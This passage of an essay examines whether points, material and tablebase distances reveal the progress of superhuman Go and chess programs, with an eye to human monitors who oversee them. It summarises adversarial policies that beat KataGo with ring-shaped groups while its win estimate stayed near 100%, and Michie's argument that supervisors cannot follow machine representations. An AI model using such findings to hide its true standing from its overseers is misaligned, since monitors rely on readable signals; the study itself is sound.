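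Professional game records show how much territory matters to strong players. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) collects 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021 and analyses them with KataGo. Komi, the fixed point bonus for White, varied across these games, so they allow a rough comparison of how a few points affected Black's chances of winning.

| Komi | Games | Black's chance, by KataGo's estimate | Games Black won |
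|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1,123 | 64% | 55.5% |
| 5.5 | 21,980 | 56% | 53.2% |
| 6.5 | 46,952 | 48% | 50.4% |
| 7.5 | 26,819 | 39% | 46.9% |

Between the lowest and highest komi in the table, Black's chance of winning falls by 25 percentage points in KataGo's estimates but by less than 9 in the professionals' results, or about 8 and 3 percentage points per point of komi. Strong programs waste fewer points later in the game, so a small advantage is more likely to last. The comparison is rough, since tournaments with different komi also had different players, and KataGo's figures are estimates rather than results. But it suggests that a point of real territory predicts the winner better as skill rises, which is the opposite of what one might conclude from Yudkowsky's remark. It leaves room for a narrower version of his claim, that people may be unable to see who really owns the territory and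 that a program already winning may not need more of it.

A match in 2026 also shows that the value of a lead depends on who holds it. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about three games that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, had played against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. Shin won two, the last by 11.5 points, so he lost only about 7 points of his lead in that game. Yet Morse said that FineArt, another strong program, wins around 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. Spectators can easily see an 18-point lead, but whether it is enough to win depends on how many points the leader is likely to lose.

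Morse also thought that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did during the match. But Shin was less accurate than KataGo at judging the positions at the end of those sequences. He might see two quite different continuations that both seemed to win by 7 to 9 points and be unable to tell which was better. Redmond faced a similar problem in Seoul, where he also had to explain the game to an audience as it was played.

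### Why a winning program gives points away

During game 2, commentators noticed AlphaGo making moves that seemed to give up points for nothing. Irpan, who posted notes after each game, suggested that the program might have misplayed, or might have accepted a small certain loss to remove the risk of a larger one. He favoured the second explanation, especially for moves near the end of a game that AlphaGo went on to win. *Learning to Play* notes an earlier case in the 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, when AlphaGo chose a safer move over another at move 135 of the second game.

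Irpan repeats an example from a Go discussion site, in which one move wins 90% of the time by 1 point and another wins 80% of the time by 10 points. Suppose, to complete the example, that every loss is by 5 points. The expected margins are then

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$$

The second move is better by 6.6 points on average, but AlphaGo would play the first. Irpan objected that even this example overstates what AlphaGo considered, because the program compared only the win probabilities, 90% and 80%, and not the margins.

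When several moves are about equally likely to win, a program may also choose one that loses points without making its win any safer. Go players call such a move slack. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that people first took AlphaGo's slack moves for mistakes, and later realized that the network did not favor efficient play once the win was secure.

Slack moves can even be a sign that a program is ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used them to look for cheating in online games, because most Go programs begin to play loosely once their win probability reaches about 98%. In one game where they suspected White of using a program, White played almost perfectly until move 86, when White's win probability reached 98%. After that, White played less sharply, but the win probability hardly changed. During game 5 in Seoul, spectators tried to read AlphaGo's moves the same way, taking slack moves to mean that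 it was ahead and aggressive ones to mean that it was behind. Irpan thought there was some correlation, but not a reliable one.

### Changing the objective while keeping the skill

Morandin and colleagues tested whether skill alone makes Go programs give up points unnecessarily by changing the objective of a strong program, SAI. If it does, SAI should still give up points under the new objective. SAI estimates its chance of winning for any komi, so it can choose moves as though its lead were smaller than it is. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how far this goes. At $\lambda = 0$, SAI maximizes its chance of winning. At $\lambda = 1$, it averages that chance over a range of imaginary point penalties, from zero up to the penalty that would make the current position even.

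Suppose SAI is 10 points ahead in a settled position with $\beta = 2.2$, and it can choose between a move that keeps the whole lead and one that reduces it to 5. Without penalties, both moves win more than 99.99% of the time. Averaged over penalties from 0 to 10 points, the first move wins 97% of the time and the second wins 50%, because any penalty above 5 points puts SAI behind. Averaging therefore strongly favors the move that keeps the lead, even though SAI's estimates of the two positions haven't changed.

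To see the effect on actual choices, the researchers tested 13 trained networks in five positions on a 7 by 7 board. Each position had at least two winning moves, one of which won by more. In two positions, the networks chose the higher-scoring move more than 90% of the time even at $\lambda = 0$. In the other three, they chose it more often as $\lambda$ increased. The networks stayed the same, so the change must have come from the rule for choosing moves. The board was too small to show whether the program would win by large margins against a weaker opponent.

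A follow-up on 9 by 9 boards, *SAI* (2019), measured this. Playing Black against one fixed opponent, the program won 97.2% of games by an average of 17.4 points when it played only to maximize its chance of winning. With $\lambda = 1$ and a 50% threshold on the use of penalties, it won 96.2% of games and increased its average margin by 17.3 points, almost doubling it. Playing White, the same change raised the margin from 7.5 points to 23.5 and lowered the share of wins from 97.2% to 95.5%. The program could therefore have won by many more points while winning almost as often, but it didn't because larger margins weren't rewarded.

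A setting that pursued points more aggressively increased Black's margin by 23.5 points but reduced its win rate to 91.3%, or to 70.2% without the threshold. The choice between a 90% and an 80% chance of winning involves the same trade-off. Spectators can interpret a margin more easily if the program is trying to increase it, but a program that tries too hard will sometimes lose games it could have won.

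KataGo, which became the strongest openly available Go program, includes points in its objective from the start. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that this makes the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. KataGo gets $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, plus a smaller reward for the final margin $x$:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c_{\text{score}} \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

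Here $b$ is the width of the board, $c_{\text{score}}$ sets the weight given to points, and $x_0$ is the margin KataGo predicts at the start of each search. Wu set $c_{\text{score}}$ to 0.5 for the first two days of training and to 0.4 after that.

On a full-size board with $c_{\text{score}} = 0.4$, finishing 5 points below expectation lowers KataGo's utility by about 0.066. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so this loss equals about 3.3 percentage points of win probability. Ignoring uncertainty about the final score, KataGo should therefore give up 5 points only if doing so improves its chance of winning by more than that. The curve flattens far from $x_0$, so a gain of 40 points is worth only about four times as much as a gain of 5, which discourages reckless attempts at a huge win.

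Resetting $x_0$, the centre of the curve, to the expected margin before each search also keeps the next few points valuable however large the lead is. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, a program that was 40 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve, where losing 5 points lowers the curve's value only about a fifth as much as it does at the centre. The program would then have much the same incentive to play slack moves as AlphaGo had.

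KataGo was also very strong with this objective. In Wu's tests, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, itself a superhuman program, when both searched the same number of positions per move. Superhuman play therefore doesn't have to waste points. However, Wu didn't measure how much the score reward alone changed KataGo's margins, so the SAI experiments are more direct evidence.

Territory also helped train KataGo. Besides predicting who would win, the network had to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Without these two tasks, it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu's explanation is that a map of who owned each point shows where the network misjudged the position, while the result alone shows only that it misjudged something. The benefit lasted until the end of test runs that reached roughly professional strength, which would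 be hard to explain if territory had stopped tracking success by then.

Completely replacing the reward for winning is riskier. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained on 9 by 9 boards to predict score differences instead of win probabilities. It stopped improving while still weaker than SAI. Morandin and colleagues had warned that a program that averages scores may prefer a small chance of a huge win to a large chance of winning by half a point.

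The result is different in Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles and score points for what they build. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) matched two versions of a program that chose moves by simulating possible continuations. The version that used score differences beat the one that used only wins and losses by 48 games to 2 when it moved second and by 45 to 4 when it moved first. Each version ran only 400 simulations, and a score difference carries more information per simulation than a win or loss, which may explain the result. So whether the margin makes a good objective depends on the game and the program's strength, and making a program's progress easier to read doesn't always make it play worse.

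### When the program's own estimate failed

In game 4, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was slow to reflect a mistake, so game 1 does not show that the estimate is always safer to watch than the board. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. On move 78 Lee found a move that the commentators admired, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. NPR (2016) quotes Hassabis as writing on Twitter that the output of AlphaGo's value network, which estimates the chance of winning, was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered, and it resigned after 180 moves.

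A program with accurate estimates should lose three in ten games from a 70% chance of winning, so the loss was not in itself a failure. The problem was that AlphaGo's estimate fell too late. If Hassabis was right about where the mistake came, DeepMind's engineers saw a reassuring number for eight moves after the position had gone wrong. In game 1, they had known more than the commentators because they could see AlphaGo's estimate. In game 4, the commentators at least recognized Lee's move as exceptional when he played it, although Irpan notes that AlphaGo's reply wasn't an obvious mistake at the time.

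After its estimated win probability fell, AlphaGo played several very bad moves, including one that Irpan could tell was awful even though he had played only about ten games of Go. He thought the most likely cause was the same objective that produces slack moves, because it also leads a losing program to gamble on the opponent's blunders. Each time the opponent answers correctly, the position gets worse and the next gamble looks better by comparison. Irpan called this an educated guess, since nobody could trace exactly why AlphaGo chose those moves.

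If he was right, a program may throw away points when it is winning easily or when it is losing badly, and a spectator who sees only the lost points can't tell which. At the press conference, a journalist said experts had seen moves that made no sense but had hesitated to call them mistakes. Their hesitation was reasonable after three games in which AlphaGo's odd moves had turned out well, but it made them slower to recognize a real collapse.

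KataGo's estimates have failed more severely against opponents trained to exploit it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The program gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. For most of these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate rose and fell several times. It was 91% on move 248, and KataGo lost the group on move 273.

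Searching more positions improved KataGo's judgement but didn't solve the problem. Even when it examined 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. From December 2022 its developers added positions from the attack to its training, and the original attacking program soon won hardly any games against the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

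In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers that won 65% of games against KataGo's strongest version from the end of 2023. They also won 56% against a stronger version from May 2024, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat every earlier attacker, but the last one still won 42% of games when KataGo searched the same number of positions. Using a different type of neural network didn't help either. Most of the successful attacks again used ring-shaped groups, with differences that people would find minor.

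These opponents steer the game into positions that KataGo rarely meets, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate its estimates are in ordinary games. They do show that a win probability can stay close to 100% in a lost position, even when the program is far stronger than any human player. The attacking program's estimates in the same games changed more slowly and were less confident. A monitor who could see both programs' estimates would have noticed the difference, but the attacking program had trained on exactly this kind of game.

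## Chess experiments with unequal material

Odds games can show whether material still matters at high skill, because the player who starts behind gets nothing in return for the missing piece. An experimenter can keep the deficit the same and vary the skill gap between the players.

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise and fall with results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 150 points above should score about 70%, counting a draw as half a win. International Masters usually have ratings of about 2400, and grandmasters 2500 or more. A performance rating is the rating that would match a player's results in a particular event.

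### A superhuman engine without a rook

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, an account from the Lc0 project, which develops the engine, covers 38 games. Leela started without a rook in 31 of them. Its opponents had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer.

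Leela played without a rook but won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so Leela's performance rating was 2321. The missing rook was therefore a poor predictor of defeat in these games.

With so few games, chance alone could easily have moved the score by 13 percentage points in either direction. Many of the players were also young and probably better than their ratings. On the other hand, the schedule slightly favoured Leela, because the two players who won in the first round moved to knight odds for the second, where both lost, and played no more games with an extra rook.

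Leela's opponents rarely made obvious blunders. Leela kept the positions complicated, and they eventually overlooked something. Its deficit typically shrank gradually until the opponent made one serious mistake that made the game close, and Leela then won as the opponent made more small errors. A spectator would therefore have learned more from whether the deficit was shrinking than from its initial size. The people who beat Leela simplified into endgames they could win with their extra material.

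Lc0 also checked the players' accuracy scores on the chess site Lichess, which measure how close a player's moves come to an engine's standard. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. An extra rook evidently leaves less room for error than one would expect from its value of five points. But part of this pattern comes from how accuracy is measured, because a player who starts with a winning position and keeps it throughout gets both a high accuracy and a win.

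### Larger deficits and less time

Leela has done even better in fast games. Between February 2025 and the Jerusalem event, its rook-odds version played online against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, scoring 75% against opponents with an average rating of 2714. Its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than at rook odds in Jerusalem. The Lc0 project attributes most of the difference to the faster time control, since people play much worse in blitz. An extra rook is therefore a better sign that a person will win when they have time to think.

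The results also change with the size of the deficit. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played Leela at both knight odds and rook odds. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost the knight-odds match 14 to 2 and the rook-odds match 9.5 to 4.5. His score rose from 12.5% to 32% when Leela gave up the more valuable piece. The larger deficit may not explain the whole improvement, because he had the first move in 8 of the 14 rook-odds games. But Leela had faster hardware in that match, which would have worked against him.

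Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a test with a larger deficit. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight, which put Leela six points down by the usual piece values. The project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organizers allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead, winning 20 to 14. Felix Xie had the next best result, losing 25 to 32.

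Even so, Leela's performance rating at the slower speed was only about 2600, roughly 300 points below its rating in blitz games played without a rook. The comparison is rough, because this version of Leela had no network trained for its particular handicap. When people won, they needed more than 70 moves on average. Leela often closed the position so that its opponent had to give material back to make progress, and players left with just one extra piece often failed to win the endgame.

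From these and other games, Lc0 estimates how strong a person must be to hold Leela even at a slow time control:

| Leela starts without | Points down by the usual count | Opponent's rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 | About 2600 |
| A rook | 5 | About 2400 |
| Two knights | 6 | About 2000 |

The estimate for two knights is the least certain, since Leela played only five games at that handicap in Jerusalem and had a performance rating of 1743 against mostly young opponents. Still, the material count puts the three handicaps in the right order, though it is less reliable for the gaps between them. Going from a missing knight to a missing rook adds two points to the deficit and lowers the rating an opponent needs by 200, while going from a rook to two knights adds one point and lowers it by 400. According to Lc0, the usual piece values describe endgames better than the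 starting position, where a rook is worth only about four pawns.

Material therefore still affects Leela's results, even though the material count is a misleading guide to who will win. As the deficit grows, Leela can only beat weaker opponents. But a five-point deficit against a player rated 2166 doesn't mean Leela is losing, because its advantage in skill is larger than the handicap.

### An engine trained to play from behind

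Leela's developers trained it specifically for odds games, so its results don't measure chess skill alone. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training the network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. The new network then scored 83% against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman (14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses), with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Komodo Dragon, another very strong engine, had scored 33% in three matches against grandmasters under the same conditions (3 wins, 8 draws, 10 losses).

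The opponents differed, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what the training achieved. But both engines are far stronger than any grandmaster in ordinary chess, which suggests that playing well from behind is partly a separate skill. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* supports this, reporting that ordinary Leela networks played much worse when they started with fewer pieces. Without a bishop, they neglected weaknesses in their pawns, as if the bishop were still there to cover them.

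The training also makes some of Leela's moves hard to judge. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsened its position. It also describes Leela choosing pawn structures that few people have experience with. An equally strong engine would probably punish the retreat, but people often don't. A strong spectator could correctly call such a move objectively bad and still be wrong to think it reduced Leela's chances in that game.

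People disagree about how much this depends on human weakness. One forum user argued that the approach works well against people but probably not against other engines. Kaufman replied that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against anyone, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. The deficit is one point either way, but it is a larger share of the remaining material at 5 to 4. A spectator can easily account for this by counting all the pieces left on the board as well as the difference between the sides.

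Kaufman said tests had shown that the odds versions of Leela were far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He thought their advantage was probably smaller but still clear against conventional engines. But these comparisons measure how well an engine plays from behind, and don't show that Leela could beat an equally strong engine after starting without a rook.

Most of these results come from people who work on Leela. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the odds versions on his home computers, chooses their networks and tunes their settings. The odds versions play publicly on Lichess, however, so others can check the games from Jerusalem move by move.

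### What AlphaZero learned about material

AlphaZero trained without human games or any reward for capturing pieces, so it would learn to value material only if material helped it win. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied when its neural network began to value material.

The researchers saved copies of the network at intervals during a million training steps. They gave each copy positions from human games and recorded its evaluation, which runs from $-1$ for a certain loss to $1$ for a certain win. Then they looked for a simple formula that would predict the evaluation from features people understand:

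$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n + b)$$

Each $c$ is a feature of the position, such as material, king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Most of the features came from the engine Stockfish 8. Each weight $w$ sets how much its feature contributes to the prediction, $b$ is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between $-1$ and $1$. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They also put the features on a common scale so that the weights could be compared.

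Material was the first feature to help predict AlphaZero's evaluation, after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. In a separate fit that used only the number of each type of piece, the piece values settled close to the textbook ones after 128,000 steps. Piece counts still helped predict the evaluation after AlphaZero had learned to consider much more than material.

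McGrath and colleagues also tried to read material from the network's internal layers. Stockfish's material score, which includes adjustments for the position, became harder to read in the later layers of a well-trained network, while a plain difference in piece counts became easier to read. The network may therefore have kept a simple count while departing from Stockfish's adjustments. The researchers caution, however, that this method can't establish how a network uses the information it contains.

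The study used positions from human games, which limits what it can show about AlphaZero's own games. Using human games let the researchers compare every copy of the network on the same positions. But people blunder pieces more often than AlphaZero does, so human games probably contain more large, uncompensated deficits. The study also measured the network's evaluation of each position, not who went on to win.

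*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) fills part of this gap. It fitted a similar formula to the results of 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move, and obtained the near-textbook piece values mentioned earlier. The method doesn't produce such values automatically. When pawns could also move sideways, a knight's value fell from about three pawns to 1.8.

Material therefore still helped predict the winner between two equally strong, superhuman players. But the study reports the value of each piece relative to a pawn, not how accurately the total material count predicted results. A rook could be worth the same number of pawns at every skill level even if material became much less correlated with winning.

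### AlphaZero's sacrifices

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study by McGrath and colleagues, compared how AlphaZero played at different stages of training by looking at 100 games from each of three pairings. The version with 16,000 training steps often lost material to the version with 32,000 by mistake, because it misjudged exchanges in complicated positions.

The 32,000-step version sometimes underestimated attacks by the 64,000-step version, including attacks that began with a long-term sacrifice of material. But when the 64,000-step version sacrificed material against the 128,000-step version, its opponent could sometimes accept the sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material.

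A sacrifice by the middle version could therefore be a good sign against a weaker opponent and a bad one against a stronger opponent. The hidden advantage behind a sacrifice depends on the opponent, whereas the model of compensated sacrifices in the theory section treated it as fixed. An attack on the king, for example, is worth more against someone who defends badly, so even an expert can't always judge a sacrifice from the position alone.

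Kramnik formed these views before he saw the study's measurements, which makes it less likely that he was looking to confirm them. But they are still one expert's impressions of sampled games. The study doesn't count the sacrifices or report how often each version won after making one.

### What an advantage is worth between equal players

To find out whether a lead predicts the winner better as skill rises, it helps to look at players who are equally strong. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has done this with large collections of human games. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), he used positions from games in which both players had ratings within 10 points of 2000. He compared an engine's evaluation of each position with the players' eventual results. The average score closely followed the curve

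$$e(v) = A + \frac{1 - 2A}{1 + e^{-Bv}}$$

where $v$ is the player's advantage in pawns and $B$ is how steeply the expected score rises with it. $A$ is the score that players still get from hopeless positions. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), a set of notes from Regan's course, puts $A$ at about 0.025, which would correspond to winning one hopeless position in 40 or drawing one in 20. The notes also warn that the analysis treats positions from the same game as independent, although they share a result, so the data are less plentiful than they look.

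At this level, an advantage of one pawn gives an expected score of about 70%, the same as a rating advantage of 150 points. With $A = 0.025$, this implies $B$ is about 0.9. A player five pawns behind would then score only about 4% against an equally strong opponent, compared with the 71% that Leela scored in Jerusalem playing without a rook.

The curve gets steeper as ratings rise. Regan wrote that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner but would come close to deciding a game between Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, and his challenger. By this measure, a lead predicts the result better among stronger players because they throw away fewer winning positions. Professional Go results and KataGo's estimates showed the same pattern for points of territory.

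The size of the effect is less clear. In an earlier post, *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan described the curve as only a little flatter for weaker players. A difference in rating between the two players had a much stronger effect, moving the whole curve sideways. The rating gap may therefore matter more than the players' overall strength.

Regan's horizontal axis also shows an engine's evaluation rather than a count of pieces. If a player has sacrificed a knight for a winning attack, the engine rates that player as ahead. The curves therefore show that strong players make better use of a real advantage, but they don't show that the side with more pieces is more likely to have one.

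Stockfish's results against itself extend the comparison to superhuman play. According to its documentation, Stockfish's developers redefined the unit of evaluation because the engine had become much stronger and its evaluations depended less on material. An evaluation of $+1.0$ now means that the engine has a 50% chance of beating an equally strong engine and will very likely draw if it doesn't win. At $0.0$, almost every game is a draw.

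Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the settings from an update based on about 2 million games. For a typical middlegame position, they imply

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-v)/0.199}}$$

Counting draws as half a win gives the following comparison with players rated about 2000:

| Advantage in the engine's pawns | Expected score, players rated about 2000 | Expected score, Stockfish against itself |
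|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 96% |

The two columns use different engines' scales, so the exact differences don't mean much. According to the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, Lichess uses another curve, which gives only 59% for an advantage of one pawn. But the shape of Stockfish's curve is informative. Its expected score hardly changes for small advantages and then rises very quickly, because an equally strong opponent can draw a slightly worse position but not a much worse one.

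Greater skill therefore doesn't make every lead more valuable. A small advantage may be worth less to a superhuman engine than to a club player, whose opponent is more likely to make the further mistake that loses the game. AlphaZero's games against itself fit this explanation, although White's advantage in them was the first move rather than extra material. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports that with a minute per move instead of a second, AlphaZero played better and drew more often, and White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%.

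Engine testers face a version of the restriction of range described in the theory section. When two top engines start from a balanced position, they draw nearly all their games, so it is hard to tell from the results which engine is better. Testers therefore use opening positions that already favour one side, which produces more wins and losses, much as removing a piece does in an odds game.

Stockfish's developers also recalibrate its evaluation as the engine changes. After the September 2026 update, a position that had previously shown $+0.78$ showed $+1.00$. The update changed only the displayed numbers, not how Stockfish plays. Recalibration keeps the evaluation useful for predicting results, but doesn't make it easy to understand.

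### Who is behind, against whom, and by choice or not

Leela's success without a rook is compatible with the steeper curves for stronger players. Regan's work suggests treating a material deficit as a loss of rating points, which a rating advantage can offset. If each pawn is worth 150 points, as it is around a rating of 2000, and this holds for large deficits too, then losing a rook, or five pawns' worth of material, is equivalent to losing 750 points. An engine rated 1,000 points above its opponent would still have an effective advantage of 250 points and an expected score of 81%, while one rated only 500 points above would have an expected score of 19%.

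The engine starts five points down in both cases, but it is the clear favourite in one and will probably lose in the other. Even when the engine is the favourite, the missing rook greatly lowers its expected score, which would otherwise be over 99%. These figures are only illustrative, because the value of a pawn varies with skill and the largest skill gaps are far outside the range of the human games that Regan studied.

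A monitor who knows the size of the skill gap can correct for it. Results from earlier games with the same engine, handicap and kind of opponent would show how likely the engine is to win without a rook. A monitor who uses a rule learned from games between equally skilled people will be much too pessimistic about the engine. Applying Leela's record to a match between equal engines would make the monitor too optimistic about the side with less material.

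Deficits that a player chose are harder to interpret, and correcting for skill is not enough, because the player may have gained compensation or misjudged the sacrifice, as one version of AlphaZero did against a stronger one. To measure the difference directly, researchers would need to compare how often players win after blundering a piece and after deliberately sacrificing one, using games between equal players at many ratings. The odds games include only deficits imposed at the start, while the AlphaZero studies and Regan's curves mix blunders with sacrifices. The evidence that being behind in material can become a good sign for strong players is therefore still mostly theory and expert judgement.

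## Solved chess endgames: exact progress that people cannot see

Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stored the answers in databases called endgame tablebases. For a won position, a tablebase can give the exact number of moves to checkmate. This measures a player's progress exactly, unlike the game's result or an engine's estimate of who is winning. Researchers can therefore tell whether each move brings a player closer to winning, and compare this with what experts see on the board.

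### Working backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson built one of the first tablebases at Bell Laboratories, for king and queen against king and rook. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) retells his explanation of the method. The program lists every legal position, about 1.9 million, and marks those that are already checkmate with a 0. It then takes back one move from each checkmate and marks the resulting positions with a 1, because the player to move can give checkmate at once. Next, it marks a position with a 2 if every legal move leads to a position marked 1, because the player to move can't escape. The program continues until it finds nothing more to mark.

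The marks count half-moves, meaning moves by one player. If $D(q)$ is the mark of a position $q$ that the player can reach in one move, then

$$D_{\text{winning}} = 1 + \min_q D(q), \qquad D_{\text{losing}} = 1 + \max_q D(q)$$

In perfect play, the winning player chooses the shortest win and the losing player holds out as long as possible, so the distance to checkmate falls by exactly one with each half-move. If a player is 39 half-moves from giving checkmate, a perfect move leaves 38. A slower move that still wins might leave 44, which sets the player back by six half-moves, or three full moves.

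Thompson's program ran for half a day on a mainframe and marked more than 1.7 million positions. The longest win took 31 moves. Many of the unmarked positions are draws. In one of these, known for over two hundred years, the rook can keep giving check forever.

By the usual piece values, the player with the queen is four points ahead in all of these positions, whether checkmate is one move away or 31, and even when the rook is about to win the queen. The count correctly indicates that the queen usually wins, but it can't show progress because it doesn't change until someone captures a piece.

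### Grandmasters against a perfect defender

Strong players expected to win this endgame easily. In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, tried it against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which defended using the tablebase. According to Friedel, Browne started from one of only two positions that need the full 31 moves. He had 50, because a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves (DavidMMIX, *Browne v Belle*). He prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50 (Rubery, *MARK RUBERY CHESS*). Since no win in this endgame needs more than 31 moves, Browne took at least 19 more moves than necessary even in the game he won.

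A spectator at the first game saw a grandmaster make 45 moves without capturing anything, but a perfect player could also have made 30 consecutive moves that looked just as fruitless.

Chess books teach the player with the queen to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board and separate it from its rook. But a king at the edge isn't a reliable sign that checkmate is near. Rubery gives a position in which the defending king is at the edge and checkmate is still 19 moves away. The rook keeps the attacking king at a distance, which grandmaster John Nunn calls a "third-rank defence".

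People can learn to see some of this progress. Friedel once got world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to try the endgame on his home computer after a tournament round, and in a hurried attempt they failed. Peter Leko, then 14 and staying at Friedel's house, also failed, but he worked out a method in bed that night and played flawlessly the next morning. In the last 16 moves of his win, Browne repeatedly put Belle in zugzwang, where a player must move but every move makes things worse. A spectator who knew that pattern could have followed his progress when the piece count showed none.

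Longer wins seem to have no such patterns. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves if the players ignore the 50-move rule. Friedel calls the play of these databases "completely incomprehensible". The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that in wins lasting more than 200 moves, a grandmaster would do no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used chess endgames to explain why people can follow some programs and not others. A program can rely almost entirely on stored answers to every position or almost entirely on calculation. For queen against rook, nobody can do either in their head. Storing every answer takes 1.9 million entries, and calculating a 31-move win from scratch would mean examining about $10^{29}$ lines of play, even with only three choices at each half-move.

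Leko's method must have been somewhere in between, with rules few enough to remember and calculations short enough to do at the board. Michie called this range the human window. Van Emden and Vellino use the same trade-off between time and memory in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* to suggest what a machine's internal representations would have to be like to resemble human thought.

In 1983 Michie and Danny Kopec, a computer scientist and strong chess player, applied the idea to automation in a report for the European Commission called *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. Engineers choose a representation because it works well on a machine, but the people who supervise the machine think in other terms. When the machine does something unexpected, they can't tell whether it has made a mistake, and if they have to take over, they don't understand the situation. Michie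 and Kopec proposed building systems out of concepts that people can use, even at some loss of efficiency. Adding an explanation afterwards may not help, since a tablebase contains only distances and no reasons that could be explained.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a related argument about industrial plants. Automation can expand the operator's problems instead of removing them, because the operator is still responsible for abnormal conditions. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

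The queen-against-rook endgame supports part of Michie and Kopec's argument, because grandmasters who knew the rules and the goal still couldn't follow perfect play at first sight. But Leko and Browne learned to win without anyone changing the machine, so training the human monitor can also help when the task is small enough. It is hard to imagine anyone learning to play a 500-move win this way.

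### Why Leela wandered

In drawn positions, Thompson's program would give up its queen for the rook at any point, since the result was a draw either way. A person would keep the queen and hope for a mistake, but the tablebase rated moves as if the opponent would always reply perfectly.

Leela Chess Zero did something similar in won endgames, which users called "trolling". In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, a user complained that Leela reached winning endgames like a grandmaster and then played aimlessly, taking as long as possible to win with a queen with hardly any pieces left.

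Leela estimates the result of a game, and a win in 60 moves counts as much as a win in 5. Suppose it values a move that mates in 5 and a move that mates in 25 both at 0.999, and a move that only draws at 0.02. It will avoid the draw, but its choice between the two wins will depend on tiny errors in its estimates and on which moves its network tends to propose. It faces the same choice on the next move, so it may return to an earlier position. Under the 50-move rule, too long a delay can turn the win into a draw, but this has little effect on Leela's choices until its search reaches that draw.

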